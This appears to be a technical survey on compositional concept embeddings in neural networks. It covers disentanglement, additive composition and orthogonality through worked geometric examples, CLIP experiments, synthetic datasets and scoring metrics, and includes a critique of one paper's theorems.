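# Structural properties of compositional concept embeddings and the training objectives that induce them

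## Concepts, embeddings and combinations

A neural network converts each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Compositional concept embeddings are vectors inside a network that stand for single concepts, such as "red" or "cube", and combine, usually by addition, into the vector for a red cube. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks represent and compute internally, look for such vectors in existing models. Others change the training procedure so that models learn them. Much of the evidence comes from image models and artificial scenes of coloured shapes, because the experimenter knows exactly which concepts each scene contains.

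The encoder is the part of the network that computes the embedding. It is a function z = f(x), where x is the input and z is a point in a space of d dimensions, with d often several hundred or more. CLIP, an OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, has one encoder for images and one for captions, and its training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

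An attribute is a property whose values exclude one another, such as colour or shape. A concept is one value of an attribute, such as red or cube. A combination takes one concept from every attribute, so in a world with only colour and shape, a red cube is a combination. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses the words in roughly this way, but other papers differ. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) calls colour itself a "concept" and red one of its values, and *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "factors".

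An image model has no ready-made embedding of red, since every red thing in a picture also has a shape. Stein and colleagues estimate one by averaging the embeddings of all pictures with red objects. Trager and colleagues do something similar with captions, then subtract the mean of all the embeddings, so that the vector for red represents how red things differ from the average. Any "red direction" found this way therefore depends on which other colours are in the set.

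Combinations matter partly because they far outnumber concepts. With k attributes of n values each, there are n^k combinations but only kn concepts, so six attributes with ten values each give a million combinations and 60 concepts. No training set covers all million, and trying to collect one that did would be hopeless (Uselis and colleagues give a pink cat on the moon as an example of a combination nobody photographs). If the vector for a combination is the sum of its concepts' vectors, 60 vectors are enough to represent every combination, including held-out ones, which are absent from training even though each of their concepts is present.

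Trager and colleagues tested this on MIT-States, a set of photographs labeled with adjective-object pairs. The standard way to classify a picture with CLIP is to compare its embedding with the embedding of every possible caption, of which there are 28,175 here. They replaced each caption's vector with the sum of one vector for the adjective and one for the object. A picture's match with a sum is the sum of its matches with the parts, so they needed only 360 vectors. Accuracy on the full pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Accuracy was low with both methods, but using sums instead of full captions sacrificed little or no accuracy.

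Compositional embeddings help interpretability because what one learns about a concept in one context applies in others. If "red" had one direction for cubes and an unrelated one for spheres, finding the first would reveal nothing about red spheres, and one would have to search again for every kind of object. When concept vectors combine, one can explain a prediction as a sum of known parts, or build a classifier for bird species from beak shapes, wing colours and habitats. One can also try to edit a single trait of a model, such as a chatbot's truthfulness, without changing the others.

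Concepts that seem to work individually may still fail to combine. Stein and colleagues give an example from CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, produced one direction that picked out white birds and another that picked out small birds. The sum of the two did not pick out small white birds.

A linear probe is the simplest way to test whether an embedding holds a concept. The experimenter freezes the network, collects embeddings of labelled inputs and trains a linear classifier on them. A classifier for colour has a weight vector w and an offset b for each colour, and it predicts the colour with the highest score w·z + b, where z is the embedding. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term and showed experimentally that classes become steadily easier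 to separate linearly in deeper layers. The restriction to linear classifiers matters because, as Uselis and colleagues point out, a powerful enough classifier could memorise which embedding belongs to which combination, which would make almost any encoder look compositional.

A successful probe shows that colour can be recovered from an embedding, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this correlational nature among the method's weaknesses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise urge care over what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Probing also leaves a more geometrical gap, which a small example illustrates.

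### Two colours and two shapes

A world with two attributes, colour (red or blue) and shape (cube or sphere), has four combinations. Suppose the encoder maps each combination to a single point. Here are three ways the points might be arranged.

| Arrangement | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Slanted parallelogram | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (−1.8, −0.6) |
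| Tetrahedron | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In the square, the first coordinate is colour and the second is shape. Changing red to blue moves a point two units to the left, and changing cube to sphere moves it two units down.

The parallelogram is the square pushed over, with sides still of length 2. A change of colour is still a move of two units to the left, but a change from cube to sphere is now a move of (−1.6, −1.2), which goes left as well as down. The angle between the two moves has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 37. The red sphere and the blue cube are therefore the closest pair in the figure, even though they have no concept in common.

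The tetrahedron needs a third coordinate in addition to the square's two. This coordinate is the product of the first two, which is +1 for the red cube and the blue sphere and −1 for the red sphere and the blue cube. Its value depends on the combination of colour and shape, so neither alone determines it. All four points are equally far apart (about 2.83), so a red cube is no nearer to a red sphere than to a blue sphere.

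A linear probe for colour classifies every point correctly in all three arrangements, and so does one for shape. Probe accuracy therefore does not distinguish the arrangements, although they differ a good deal in how colour and shape relate.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same example to brains. It compares four stimuli (red or blue, circle or triangle) at the corners of a square with four at random positions. If a linear classifier learns to tell circles from triangles using only red stimuli, it also works for blue ones on the square, but not with random positions. The advantage of random positions is that a linear classifier can split the points into any two pairs. On the square, no straight line separates the red circle and the blue triangle from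 the other two stimuli. The parallelogram has the same limitation, but the tetrahedron doesn't, because its third coordinate separates these pairs. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on the task.

The third coordinate also has a counterpart in living animals. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques a colour and then a shape. A blue square or a green diamond brought a reward and the other two pairings did not, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted reward. The researchers recorded 376 neurons over the course of training. In the early sessions, they could decode colour, shape and whether the pairing was rewarded from the activity. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but the rewarded pairing had not. A linear readout could not have separated rewarded from unrewarded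 pairings using an embedding built only from separate colour and shape parts, so the square is not ideal for every purpose.

### Checking for structure and training for it

One of the two ways to get concept vectors that combine is to train a network as usual and look for them afterwards. Such post-hoc methods leave the network's weights unchanged. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes the usual steps when nobody has labelled the concepts in advance. The researcher splits the network in two and records the activations at the split for a whole dataset. A second, smaller model then learns a set of concept dimensions from those activations. Someone gives each dimension a human-readable label, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the last step is to estimate how much each dimension matters for the network's predictions.

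The other way is to put the structure into the loss function. A loss function takes the network's outputs on training examples and returns a single number, lower for better performance. Training consists of many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the number. For a classifier the standard choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. Cross-entropy has no explicit term for where the embeddings should lie. A network at the corners of the square and a network at the corners of the tetrahedron can both name every colour and shape correctly, and the loss may have little to choose between them. An objective for structure adds a second term:

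L = L_task + λ · L_structure

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, L_structure increases as the embeddings deviate from the desired geometry, and λ sets the weight of L_structure relative to L_task.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for the second approach. Post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, it says, but aren't guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimises prediction and the structure that an explanation needs may never have formed. If changing the colour shifts the embeddings of cubes in one direction and those of spheres in another, a post-hoc analysis can detect this but can't change it. The argument seems right, but ordinary training can still produce a partial version of the structure, as Uselis and colleagues find in a range of standard image models.

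Extra terms also have drawbacks. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models with built-in interpretability, reports that added constraints can make optimisation harder and training more expensive. The survey also recommends testing such models with post-hoc tools. These tools seem hard to do without, because a low value of L_structure on the training data shows only that the embeddings of those examples have the wanted geometry. Checking whether held-out combinations also have it requires measurement after training.

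The distinction between the approaches is less clear in one common case, where a small model learns concepts from a finished network's activations. Researchers can add structural terms to the small model's loss function while keeping the network fixed. These terms shape how the small model describes the network, but they can't give the network any structure that its embeddings lack.

### What a sum of concepts leaves out

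Adding concept vectors does not always capture the meaning of a phrase. Stein and colleagues mention the example of "hot dog", where the sum of the vectors for hot and dog should describe a dog that is hot. To represent the food, the phrase needs its own vector or a correction to the sum. They also note that a flat list of concepts cannot distinguish "(small blue) car", where small and blue jointly modify the car, from "small (blue car)", where small modifies a blue car. Addition gives the same result regardless of order or grouping, so both phrases become small + blue + car.

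Context causes a milder version of the problem. When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected what "green" meant. They then averaged over five colours and four objects to get separate vectors for green and for house. When they fed the generator the sum of these two vectors, "green" meant the colour. The averaging had removed whatever was specific to that pair of words, which helps if one wants a house painted green but not if one wants a greenhouse.

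Scenes with several objects are the hardest case in practice. A red cube next to a blue sphere and a blue cube next to a red sphere contain the same four concepts, so an unordered sum gives them the same vector. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that the two scenes must also coincide in CLIP-like spaces if the embeddings of objects and attributes meet a set of seemingly reasonable conditions. At first sight, CLIP's behaviour fits this result. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped. On three artificial datasets, CLIP was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

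But the same researchers then trained linear probes on the image embeddings alone, one per object, to predict that object's colour. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered shapes, the probes reached 96% on colour-object pairings absent from their training, with eight colours to choose from. Probes on caption embeddings reached 100%. For comparison, they also trained encoders only to list which attributes were present, and probes on those encoders' image embeddings reached 66%. So CLIP's embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object, and the failure arises when the model matches pictures with captions. CLIP's embeddings evidently don't satisfy all the conditions of the proof.

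How much a flat list leaves out also depends on which attributes the experimenter chooses. Using separate probes for the colour of the cube and the colour of the sphere treats these as two attributes, so the two swapped scenes become different combinations. The list is then longer, and the experimenter has to write it before knowing what objects a scene will contain.

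## Disentanglement, additive composition and orthogonality

Linear probes recover colour and shape equally well from the square, the parallelogram and the tetrahedron, so distinguishing these arrangements requires definitions of the geometry itself. Researchers mostly use disentanglement, additive composition and cross-attribute orthogonality. Disentanglement has at least two definitions, and the implications among the three properties depend on which one is used.

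Let z(a, b) be the embedding of the combination with colour a and shape b, and let u₀ be the mean of all the embeddings, counting each combination once. The concept vector u_a is the mean embedding of all combinations with colour a, minus u₀. In the parallelogram, u₀ is the origin, the vector for red is (1, 0) and the vector for cube is (0.8, 0.6). The concept vectors of one attribute sum to zero, so with only two colours, the vector for blue is the negative of the vector for red.

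### The three definitions

In its narrowest reading, disentanglement gives each attribute one coordinate of its own:

z(a, b) = (f(a), g(b)), where f(a) and g(b) are single numbers.

The square has this form but loses it when rotated by 45 degrees, because each coordinate then depends on both colour and shape. The rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged. Some attributes also need more than one number. Hues form a circle, which must be cut somewhere to lie along a line, and the cut puts two nearly identical hues at opposite ends.

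*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) instead defines disentanglement in terms of the ways the world can change. In its example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or step around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. Each kind of change leaves the other two properties alone. The changes form a group, which roughly means that one can chain and undo them, and this group splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. An embedding is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces such that each subgroup changes only one subspace.

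The subspaces can have any number of dimensions and any axes, so the rotated square qualifies. The parallelogram also qualifies, with the horizontal line for colour and the slanted line through (0.8, 0.6) for shape. The tetrahedron doesn't, because its third coordinate depends on both attributes.

Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which every change acts on its subspace as a matrix. In the notation of *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020), a map ρ_k takes each element of the subgroup G_k to an invertible matrix on the subspace Z_k. For a circle of hues, the matrices can be rotations, which need two dimensions.

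This definition depends on how one splits the group. Rotations can't be split by axis, with a separate subspace for each, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result in the opposite order. Other groups can be split in more than one way. In the world of two colours and two shapes, "change the colour" and "change both" generate the same group as "change the colour" and "change the shape". Take an embedding with one coordinate for shape and one for whether the object belongs to the pair red cube and blue sphere. It is disentangled under the split into "change the colour" and "change both", yet no linear probe can read colour from it. Higgins and colleagues assume that someone supplies a natural split, and they leave finding one to later work.

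Additive composition means that

z(a, b) = u₀ + u_a + u_b,

with one more term for each further attribute. Trager and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a condition on differences: the step from one combination to another depends only on the concepts that change. Red cube minus blue cube must equal red sphere minus blue sphere. This is a severe restriction. With k attributes of n values each, additive embeddings span at most 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, so the million combinations of six ten-valued attributes fit into 55. Subtracting the mean also makes the concept vectors unique. Otherwise one could add any vector to all the colours, subtract it from all the shapes and get the same sums. When embeddings aren't additive, the same averages still give the closest additive approximation in squared distance.

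Cross-attribute orthogonality requires u_a · u_b = 0 for every colour a and every shape b.

Neither of these last two properties implies the other. The parallelogram is additive, but the cosine between red and cube is 0.8. In the tetrahedron, the vectors for red, (1, 0, 0), and cube, (0, 1, 0), are orthogonal, but their sum is (1, 1, 0) and the red cube is at (1, 1, 1). The difference, (0, 0, 1), is the interaction term, which is as long as either concept vector.

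Disentanglement does imply additivity. If each subspace responds to only one attribute, then an embedding is the sum of its parts in the subspaces, and each part depends on one attribute. Trager and colleagues prove this for the linear version. They also prove a partial converse, that additive embeddings are disentangled if they span as many dimensions as additivity allows. Additive embeddings that span fewer dimensions can be entangled. For example, if a red cube is at 3 on a number line, a red sphere at 1, a blue cube at −1 and a blue sphere at −3, the embeddings are additive (colour contributes ±2 and shape ±1), but colour and shape share the only dimension, and no single threshold separates cubes from spheres.

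| Arrangement | One coordinate per attribute | Symmetry-based disentanglement | Additive | Cosine of red and cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Square rotated by 45 degrees | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Parallelogram | No | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| Tetrahedron | No | No | No | 0 |
| Number line | No | No | Yes | 1 |

### Additivity and independent attributes

Why would a network's embeddings be additive at all? For models like CLIP, Trager and colleagues give an answer in terms of probabilities. Such a model turns the match between a caption x and an image y into a joint probability,

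log p(x, y) = u_x · v_y + constant,

where u_x is the caption's embedding and v_y the image's. Colour and shape are independent given the image if learning the colour would not change the model's probabilities for the shape. With two colours and two shapes, this means that the odds ratio

p(red cube | y) · p(blue sphere | y) / [p(red sphere | y) · p(blue cube | y)]

equals 1, so its logarithm is 0. Substituting the formula above makes the constants cancel, and the logarithm becomes

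(u_red cube + u_blue sphere − u_red sphere − u_blue cube) · v_y.

The vector in brackets is zero exactly when the captions' embeddings are additive, so additive embeddings make colour and shape independent for every image. Conversely, if colour and shape are independent for every image, the vector is perpendicular to every image embedding. If the image embeddings span the whole space, the vector must then be zero, so the captions' embeddings are additive. The paper's proof covers any number of attributes and values.

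In the tetrahedron, by contrast, the bracket is (0, 0, 4). For an image embedded at (0, 0, 1), the model assigns a probability of 50% to red and 50% to cube, but 88% to the object being either a red cube or a blue sphere. Additive embeddings can't produce this kind of distribution.

Exact independence seems too strict a requirement for a good model. If a photograph of fruit is badly blurred, for example, "yellow" should make "banana" more likely. Trager and colleagues accept that the condition is strict and offer a weaker one, which requires that the most likely colour for an image be the same whichever shape one assumes, and likewise for shape. Under this condition, the additive approximations pick the same caption as the original embeddings, even if the probabilities differ. This fits CLIP's fairly small changes in accuracy when sums replaced whole captions. Trager and colleagues also show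 that the captions must be exactly additive if, for image embeddings in every direction, shape doesn't affect the full ranking of colours and colour doesn't affect the full ranking of shapes. No actual collection of images covers every direction, so I expect real models to be only approximately additive.

Something has to describe the remainder. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, split any set of embeddings into a mean, one term for each attribute, one for each pair of attributes, one for each triple and so on. Each term comes from adding and subtracting averages. For the red cube in the two-by-two world, the pair term is

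[z(red, cube) − z(red, sphere) − z(blue, cube) + z(blue, sphere)] / 4.

Embeddings are additive exactly when all the terms for two or more attributes are zero. These terms can account for most of the freedom in choosing the embeddings. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 100 combinations and therefore 100 vectors to choose. The mean accounts for one of these free vectors, colour for nine, shape for nine and the interaction term for 81.

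The decomposition also covers partial additivity. Suppose colour and shape are independent given the material. The terms that involve both colour and shape then vanish, but a colour–material term can remain. The embeddings are additive within metal objects and within rubber objects, but red may have a different direction in each group.

The earlier result concerned a model's outputs, such as captions, and the later one extends to inputs, such as the pictures a classifier receives. Here colour and shape must contribute separate factors to the ratio of any two labels' probabilities. The interaction term must then be perpendicular to the difference between those labels' vectors, but it can take any value in directions that the labels don't use. Both results apply only to the embeddings just before the final softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. They don't directly cover the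 intermediate layers, where much interpretability research takes place.

In a small experiment that supports the theory, Trager and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict one variable from two others, each with ten possible values, on data in which the two inputs were independent given the answer. When each input was a separate token, the embeddings were roughly additive even before training. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the underlying variables no longer matched the tokens, the additive structure was absent at the start and emerged during training. When the inputs were not independent given the answer, training destroyed the initial additivity. The structure of the data evidently affects whether training creates or destroys additivity. But additivity among captions that share words is weak evidence that a model has learned anything, since untrained networks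 also show some.

### Sums on a sphere

CLIP's embeddings normally have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. This creates a link between two properties that are otherwise separate. If u₀ + u_a + u_b has length 1 for every colour and shape, add the squared lengths of the red cube and the blue sphere, then subtract those of the red sphere and the blue cube. Everything cancels except

2(u_red − u_blue) · (u_cube − u_sphere) = 0.

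A parallelogram with all its corners on a sphere must be a rectangle. For embeddings of equal length, exact additivity therefore implies orthogonality.

It also makes exact additivity hard to achieve, because the sum of several vectors usually lies off the sphere. One response is to replace straight lines with geodesics, the shortest paths along a curved surface. The standard construction picks a base point on the sphere and describes every other point by the direction and length of the geodesic that leads to it. These descriptions are vectors in a flat space that touches the sphere at the base point, so they can be added there and the sum mapped back onto the sphere along its geodesic. Berasi and colleagues proposed geodesically decomposable embeddings in 2025. According to *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026), this framework splits a trained model's image embeddings into object and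 attribute directions, then recombines them to recognise object-attribute pairs.

The curvature matters more when the embeddings are more spread out. Two perpendicular steps of 10 degrees from the base point, added in the ordinary way, end about 3% off the unit sphere. With steps of 45 degrees, the error is almost 50%. Trager and colleagues still have an argument for ordinary sums, because the model's probabilities depend on exponentials of dot products, which turn a sum of attribute vectors into a product of one factor per attribute. Sums along geodesics keep the embeddings at unit length but generally lose this property, and with it the exact link to independence.

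### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

An invertible linear map T preserves additivity, since T z(a, b) is still a sum of one vector per concept. But T can change the angles between these vectors, and whether two concepts are orthogonal depends on the choice of inner product.

Whitening is a common linear map that rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. It has the same effect on angles as replacing the dot product a · b with aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For the parallelogram,

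Σ = [1.64, 0.48; 0.48, 0.36],

and Σ⁻¹ sends the cube vector (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.67). Its product with the red vector (1, 0) is now 0, down from 0.8. Both vectors keep a length of 1 under the new measure, so whitening turns the parallelogram into the square. The tetrahedron stays as it is, since its covariance matrix is already the identity, and its interaction term stays too.

This works because every combination is equally common in the example. If most of the red objects in a dataset were cubes, Σ would reflect that correlation as well as the geometry, and whitened colour and shape directions would generally not be orthogonal.

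CLIP's predictions don't determine a correct inner product for its embeddings. Multiplying every caption embedding by an invertible matrix T and every image embedding by the inverse transpose of T leaves every probability in CLIP's formula unchanged, but it can greatly change the angles between captions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point about the popular claim that models represent concepts as directions. It argues that this claim is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Orthogonality is a real property of a model if embeddings count as the same only when they differ by a rotation, but not if they can differ by any invertible map.

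Park and colleagues proposed a way to choose in 2023, for language models. Such a model scores each possible next token by the dot product of a context vector λ and a token vector γ. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can replace these with

A⁻ᵀλ and A(γ − γ₀)

for any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and the shift changes all the tokens' scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product after a particular choice of A, one that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently of each other, such as a word's gender and its language. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, it gives linear probing and steering a common geometry. (Steering means adding a vector to a model's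 activations to change its output.)

The causal inner product gives orthogonality a meaning, but it also makes orthogonality easier to obtain, because for any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them all orthogonal. Orthogonality among the concepts used to choose the inner product is therefore not a finding. A stronger result would be to fix the inner product first and then find orthogonality among other concepts.

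### Orthogonality in random embeddings

Stein and colleagues observed that when CLIP embeds simple scenes, concept vectors from different attributes are roughly orthogonal and those from the same attribute are not. They present a theorem to show that compositional concepts should have this pattern, which their method for extracting concepts relies on. However, the theorem makes the strange assumption that the embedding of each combination is a random vector with d independent standard normal coordinates, so a red cube has no more in common with a red sphere than with a blue sphere.

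Working out the angles is straightforward. Suppose there are l colours and l′ shapes, and consider a single coordinate. The average for red covers l′ combinations and the average for cube covers l. They share one combination, the red cube, so their covariance is 1/(ll′). The overall mean has variance 1/(ll′), and its covariance with each average is 1/(ll′) too. Subtracting the mean from both averages therefore gives a covariance of

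1/(ll′) − 1/(ll′) − 1/(ll′) + 1/(ll′) = 0.

The averages for two different colours share no combination, so the first term is zero and their covariance is −1/(ll′). Each centred colour average has variance 1/l′ − 1/(ll′) = (l − 1)/(ll′). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives −1/(l − 1). When d is large, the cosines are close to 0 across attributes and close to −1/(l − 1) within an attribute, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.11 for ten.

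Stein and colleagues treat these angles as characteristic of compositional concepts, but here they come from embeddings with no compositional structure. The interaction term accounts for (l − 1)(l′ − 1)/(ll′) of the expected squared length, which is 25% with two colours and two shapes, 44% with three of each and 81% with ten of each. In the two-by-two case, the embeddings are four random vectors in a space of many dimensions, so they are nearly the same distance apart and form a nearly regular tetrahedron.

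Orthogonality between attributes is therefore not evidence of additivity. A clear failure of orthogonality is more informative. Random embeddings in 512 dimensions typically give cosines across attributes within 0.1 of zero, so a cosine of 0.8 would need an explanation other than chance.

The proof in the paper's appendix agrees with this calculation about the angles. Its leading terms across attributes cancel in the same way, and its formula for the length of a concept vector is the same. For concepts within an attribute, the appendix uses only the fact that centred concept vectors sum to zero, which is true of any embeddings, including random ones.

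Stein and colleagues claim additivity in a corollary, arguing that the vector for a combination correlates only with the vectors for its own two concepts, so one can approximately reconstruct it from them. But a correlation doesn't bound the reconstruction error. With three colours and three shapes, each of the two concept vectors accounts for 2/9 of the combination vector's expected squared length, so the best reconstruction from both misses 5/9 of it. Adding the overall mean, which they treat as negligible in the proof, still leaves the 4/9 in the interaction term.

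Another theorem in the appendix drops the random vectors. It assumes that concept vectors from different attributes are orthogonal and that each one ranks samples correctly, so that every red object has a higher cosine with the red vector than every object that isn't red. It concludes that the sum of the red and cube vectors ranks red cubes above everything else. Even if true, this would be weaker than additivity, since a correct ranking barely constrains where the embeddings lie. The proof also has a gap, because it adds an inequality for colour to one for shape, but the assumption provides the colour inequality only when the other object isn't red. Suppose a red cube has cosines of 0.5 with red and 0.3 with cube, a red sphere has 0.9 and 0.2, and the blue objects have lower cosines with red. Each concept vector can still rank every object correctly, yet the sum ranks the red sphere above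 the red cube, by 1.1 to 0.8.

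## Measuring the properties on data with known concepts

Concept vectors are averages over every combination of concepts, but ordinary photographs rarely include them all. Most bananas are yellow, so the average embedding of yellow things also reflects other features of bananas. If the vectors for "yellow" and "banana" point in similar directions, the cause may be the encoder or just how often the two appear together in the photographs. Synthetic images remove this ambiguity because the experimenter sets every attribute, makes each combination equally common and can change one attribute while the others stay fixed.

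Missing combinations distort the averages even when the embeddings are perfect. Suppose the square from the earlier examples loses its blue sphere. The only blue object left is the blue cube at (−1, 1), so the average for blue is now (−1, 1), which points towards "cube" as much as towards "blue". Uselis and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures labelled with an adjective and a noun. The 80 most common adjectives and nouns make 6,400 pairs, but there are only 3,243 pictures, so many pairs have none. They therefore chose the 160 concept vectors by least squares, which brings the sums of adjective and noun vectors as close as possible to the embeddings. Least squares also recovers the right directions in the example with the missing blue sphere.

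### The datasets

| Dataset | Content | Attributes (number of values) | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat shapes on a plain background | Colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of an object on a robot arm | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal axis (10), vertical axis (10) | 64,800 |
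| PUG-Animal | Rendered animals in realistic settings | Background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 |
| CLEVR subset | One rendered object | Colour (3), shape (3) | 9 |

Uselis and colleagues prepared these versions of the first three datasets. The original dSprites has 737,280 images of white shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), with 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. They added colours and reduced the number of orientations and positions. The original MPI3D has just over a million photographs, with 40 steps along each axis of the arm. A machine set every attribute, so the dataset serves the same purpose as a strictly synthetic one. PUG-Animal is also useful because it came out after the CLIP models, and many of its pairings of animal and place are unlikely to have appeared in any captions.

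The full CLEVR dataset has 100,000 scenes of three to ten objects, with three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. Stein and colleagues used 1,001 images of single objects, about 111 for each of nine combinations. The number of images per combination affects what a score measures. If there were only one, whatever the sum of concept vectors leaves out would be an interaction, but with 111 the remainder also includes differences between images of the same combination, such as two pictures of a red cube.

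### Choosing which combinations to hold out

The most direct test of composition is to train a probe on some combinations and measure its accuracy on the rest. For example, a colour probe can be trained on three corners of the tetrahedron: the red cube, the red sphere and the blue cube. The boundary with the widest margin, which gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches, has weights (2, −1, 1) and offset 1. It classifies all three training objects correctly, with a score of 3 for both red objects and −3 for the blue cube, but it gives the held-out blue sphere a score of 1, which is on the red side. The same procedure classifies the blue sphere correctly on the square and on the parallelogram.

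Larger grids allow more ways to choose which combinations to hold out. Uselis and colleagues list several rules from earlier work. Some researchers train on a random 70% of the combinations, while others require only that every concept appear at least once. One of the sparsest designs is a cross, made up of one anchor combination and all those that differ from it in exactly one attribute. With k attributes of n values each, a cross contains 1 + k(n − 1) combinations, so six attributes with ten values each give 55 of the million possible. In their main experiment, Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on a random 10% of the combinations, and they repeated it with shares from 0.1% to 99.9%.

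These designs differ greatly in difficulty. A red heart appears in 6,000 of the 180,000 dSprites combinations, so a random tenth includes about 600 red hearts. A held-out red heart is new only in its exact size, angle and position. If the encoder had a special correction for red hearts, which additivity forbids, the probes could learn to allow for it and the test would not detect it. Detecting such a correction requires removing every red heart from the training set. The cross removes nearly all pairs in this way, because two concepts occur together only if at least one of them belongs to the anchor.

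In tests of already trained models, the held-out combinations are new to the probe, but the encoder's training data may have included them unless the dataset is one like PUG-Animal.

### Scores for individual coordinates

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores in 2018 for the narrowest kind of disentanglement, in which each attribute has its own coordinate. One first trains a model to predict every attribute from the coordinates of the embedding, and records the importance r_ij of coordinate i for attribute j. This can be the absolute weight in a linear regression or the importance that a random forest assigns. Dividing each importance by the total for its coordinate gives shares p_ij, and the disentanglement of coordinate i is

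D_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_k p_ij.

The sum is the negative of an entropy, so D_i is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps equally with all k. The overall score averages the D_i, giving more weight to coordinates with greater total importance.

Completeness asks how many coordinates an attribute needs. Here one divides each importance by the total for its attribute, which gives shares q_ij, and computes

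C_j = 1 + Σ_i q_ij log_d q_ij,

where d is the number of coordinates. C_j is 1 if a single coordinate does all the work. Informativeness is simply the prediction error, so lower is better.

The square scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness. Rotated by 45 degrees, it scores 0 for both, although colour and shape are as easy to predict as before. If red and cube are coded as +1 and blue and sphere as −1, shape in the parallelogram is z₂/0.6 and colour is z₁ − 1.33z₂. After rescaling both coordinates to unit variance, the absolute weights on z₁ and z₂ are 0 and 1 for shape, and 1.28 and 0.8 for colour. The first coordinate helps predict only colour, but the second helps predict both attributes about equally. The parallelogram therefore scores 0.42 for disentanglement and 0.52 for completeness (averaged over the two attributes).

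The tetrahedron scores a perfect 1 on both scores. Its third coordinate, which holds the interaction, isn't needed to predict colour or shape, so it has zero importance and no weight in the average. These scores therefore can't detect an interaction that has its own coordinates.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, object that measures of this type assume each factor ideally corresponds to one dimension, which isn't realistic for complex concepts learned from natural data. The objection seems especially strong for CLIP. Rotated embeddings would give the same predictions, so training gives colour no reason to line up with a coordinate. A low score for CLIP is therefore weak evidence about whether colour and shape combine in its embeddings.

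### Reconstruction scores

Andreas's tree reconstruction error (2019) measures how well one can rebuild an embedding from its parts. Each input comes with a tree that describes its structure, such as (red, cube) or (small, (blue, car)). The experimenter chooses a distance δ and a rule ∗ for combining two vectors, then fits one free vector η per concept to make the rebuilt embeddings as close as possible to the real ones. For trees with two leaves, the error is

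min over η of (1/N) Σ δ(z(a, b), η_a ∗ η_b),

where the sum covers all N inputs.

If the composition rule is addition, the error measures how far the embeddings depart from additive composition. A rule such as Aη_a + Bη_b, where A and B are matrices, can also distinguish "(small blue) car" from "small (blue car)". But a rule flexible enough to map any pair of concepts to any vector would give every encoder an error of zero.

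In *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) apply the additive idea to data not designed as a grid. For example, in a film recommender trained on viewers' ratings but no personal details, they could still compose the vector for a 50-year-old woman from separate vectors for age and gender.

Stein and colleagues adapt Andreas's approach to concept vectors that some other method has already found. For an embedding z whose concepts have vectors R(c), their compositionality score is the average of

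min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖z − Σ_c λ_c R(c)‖.

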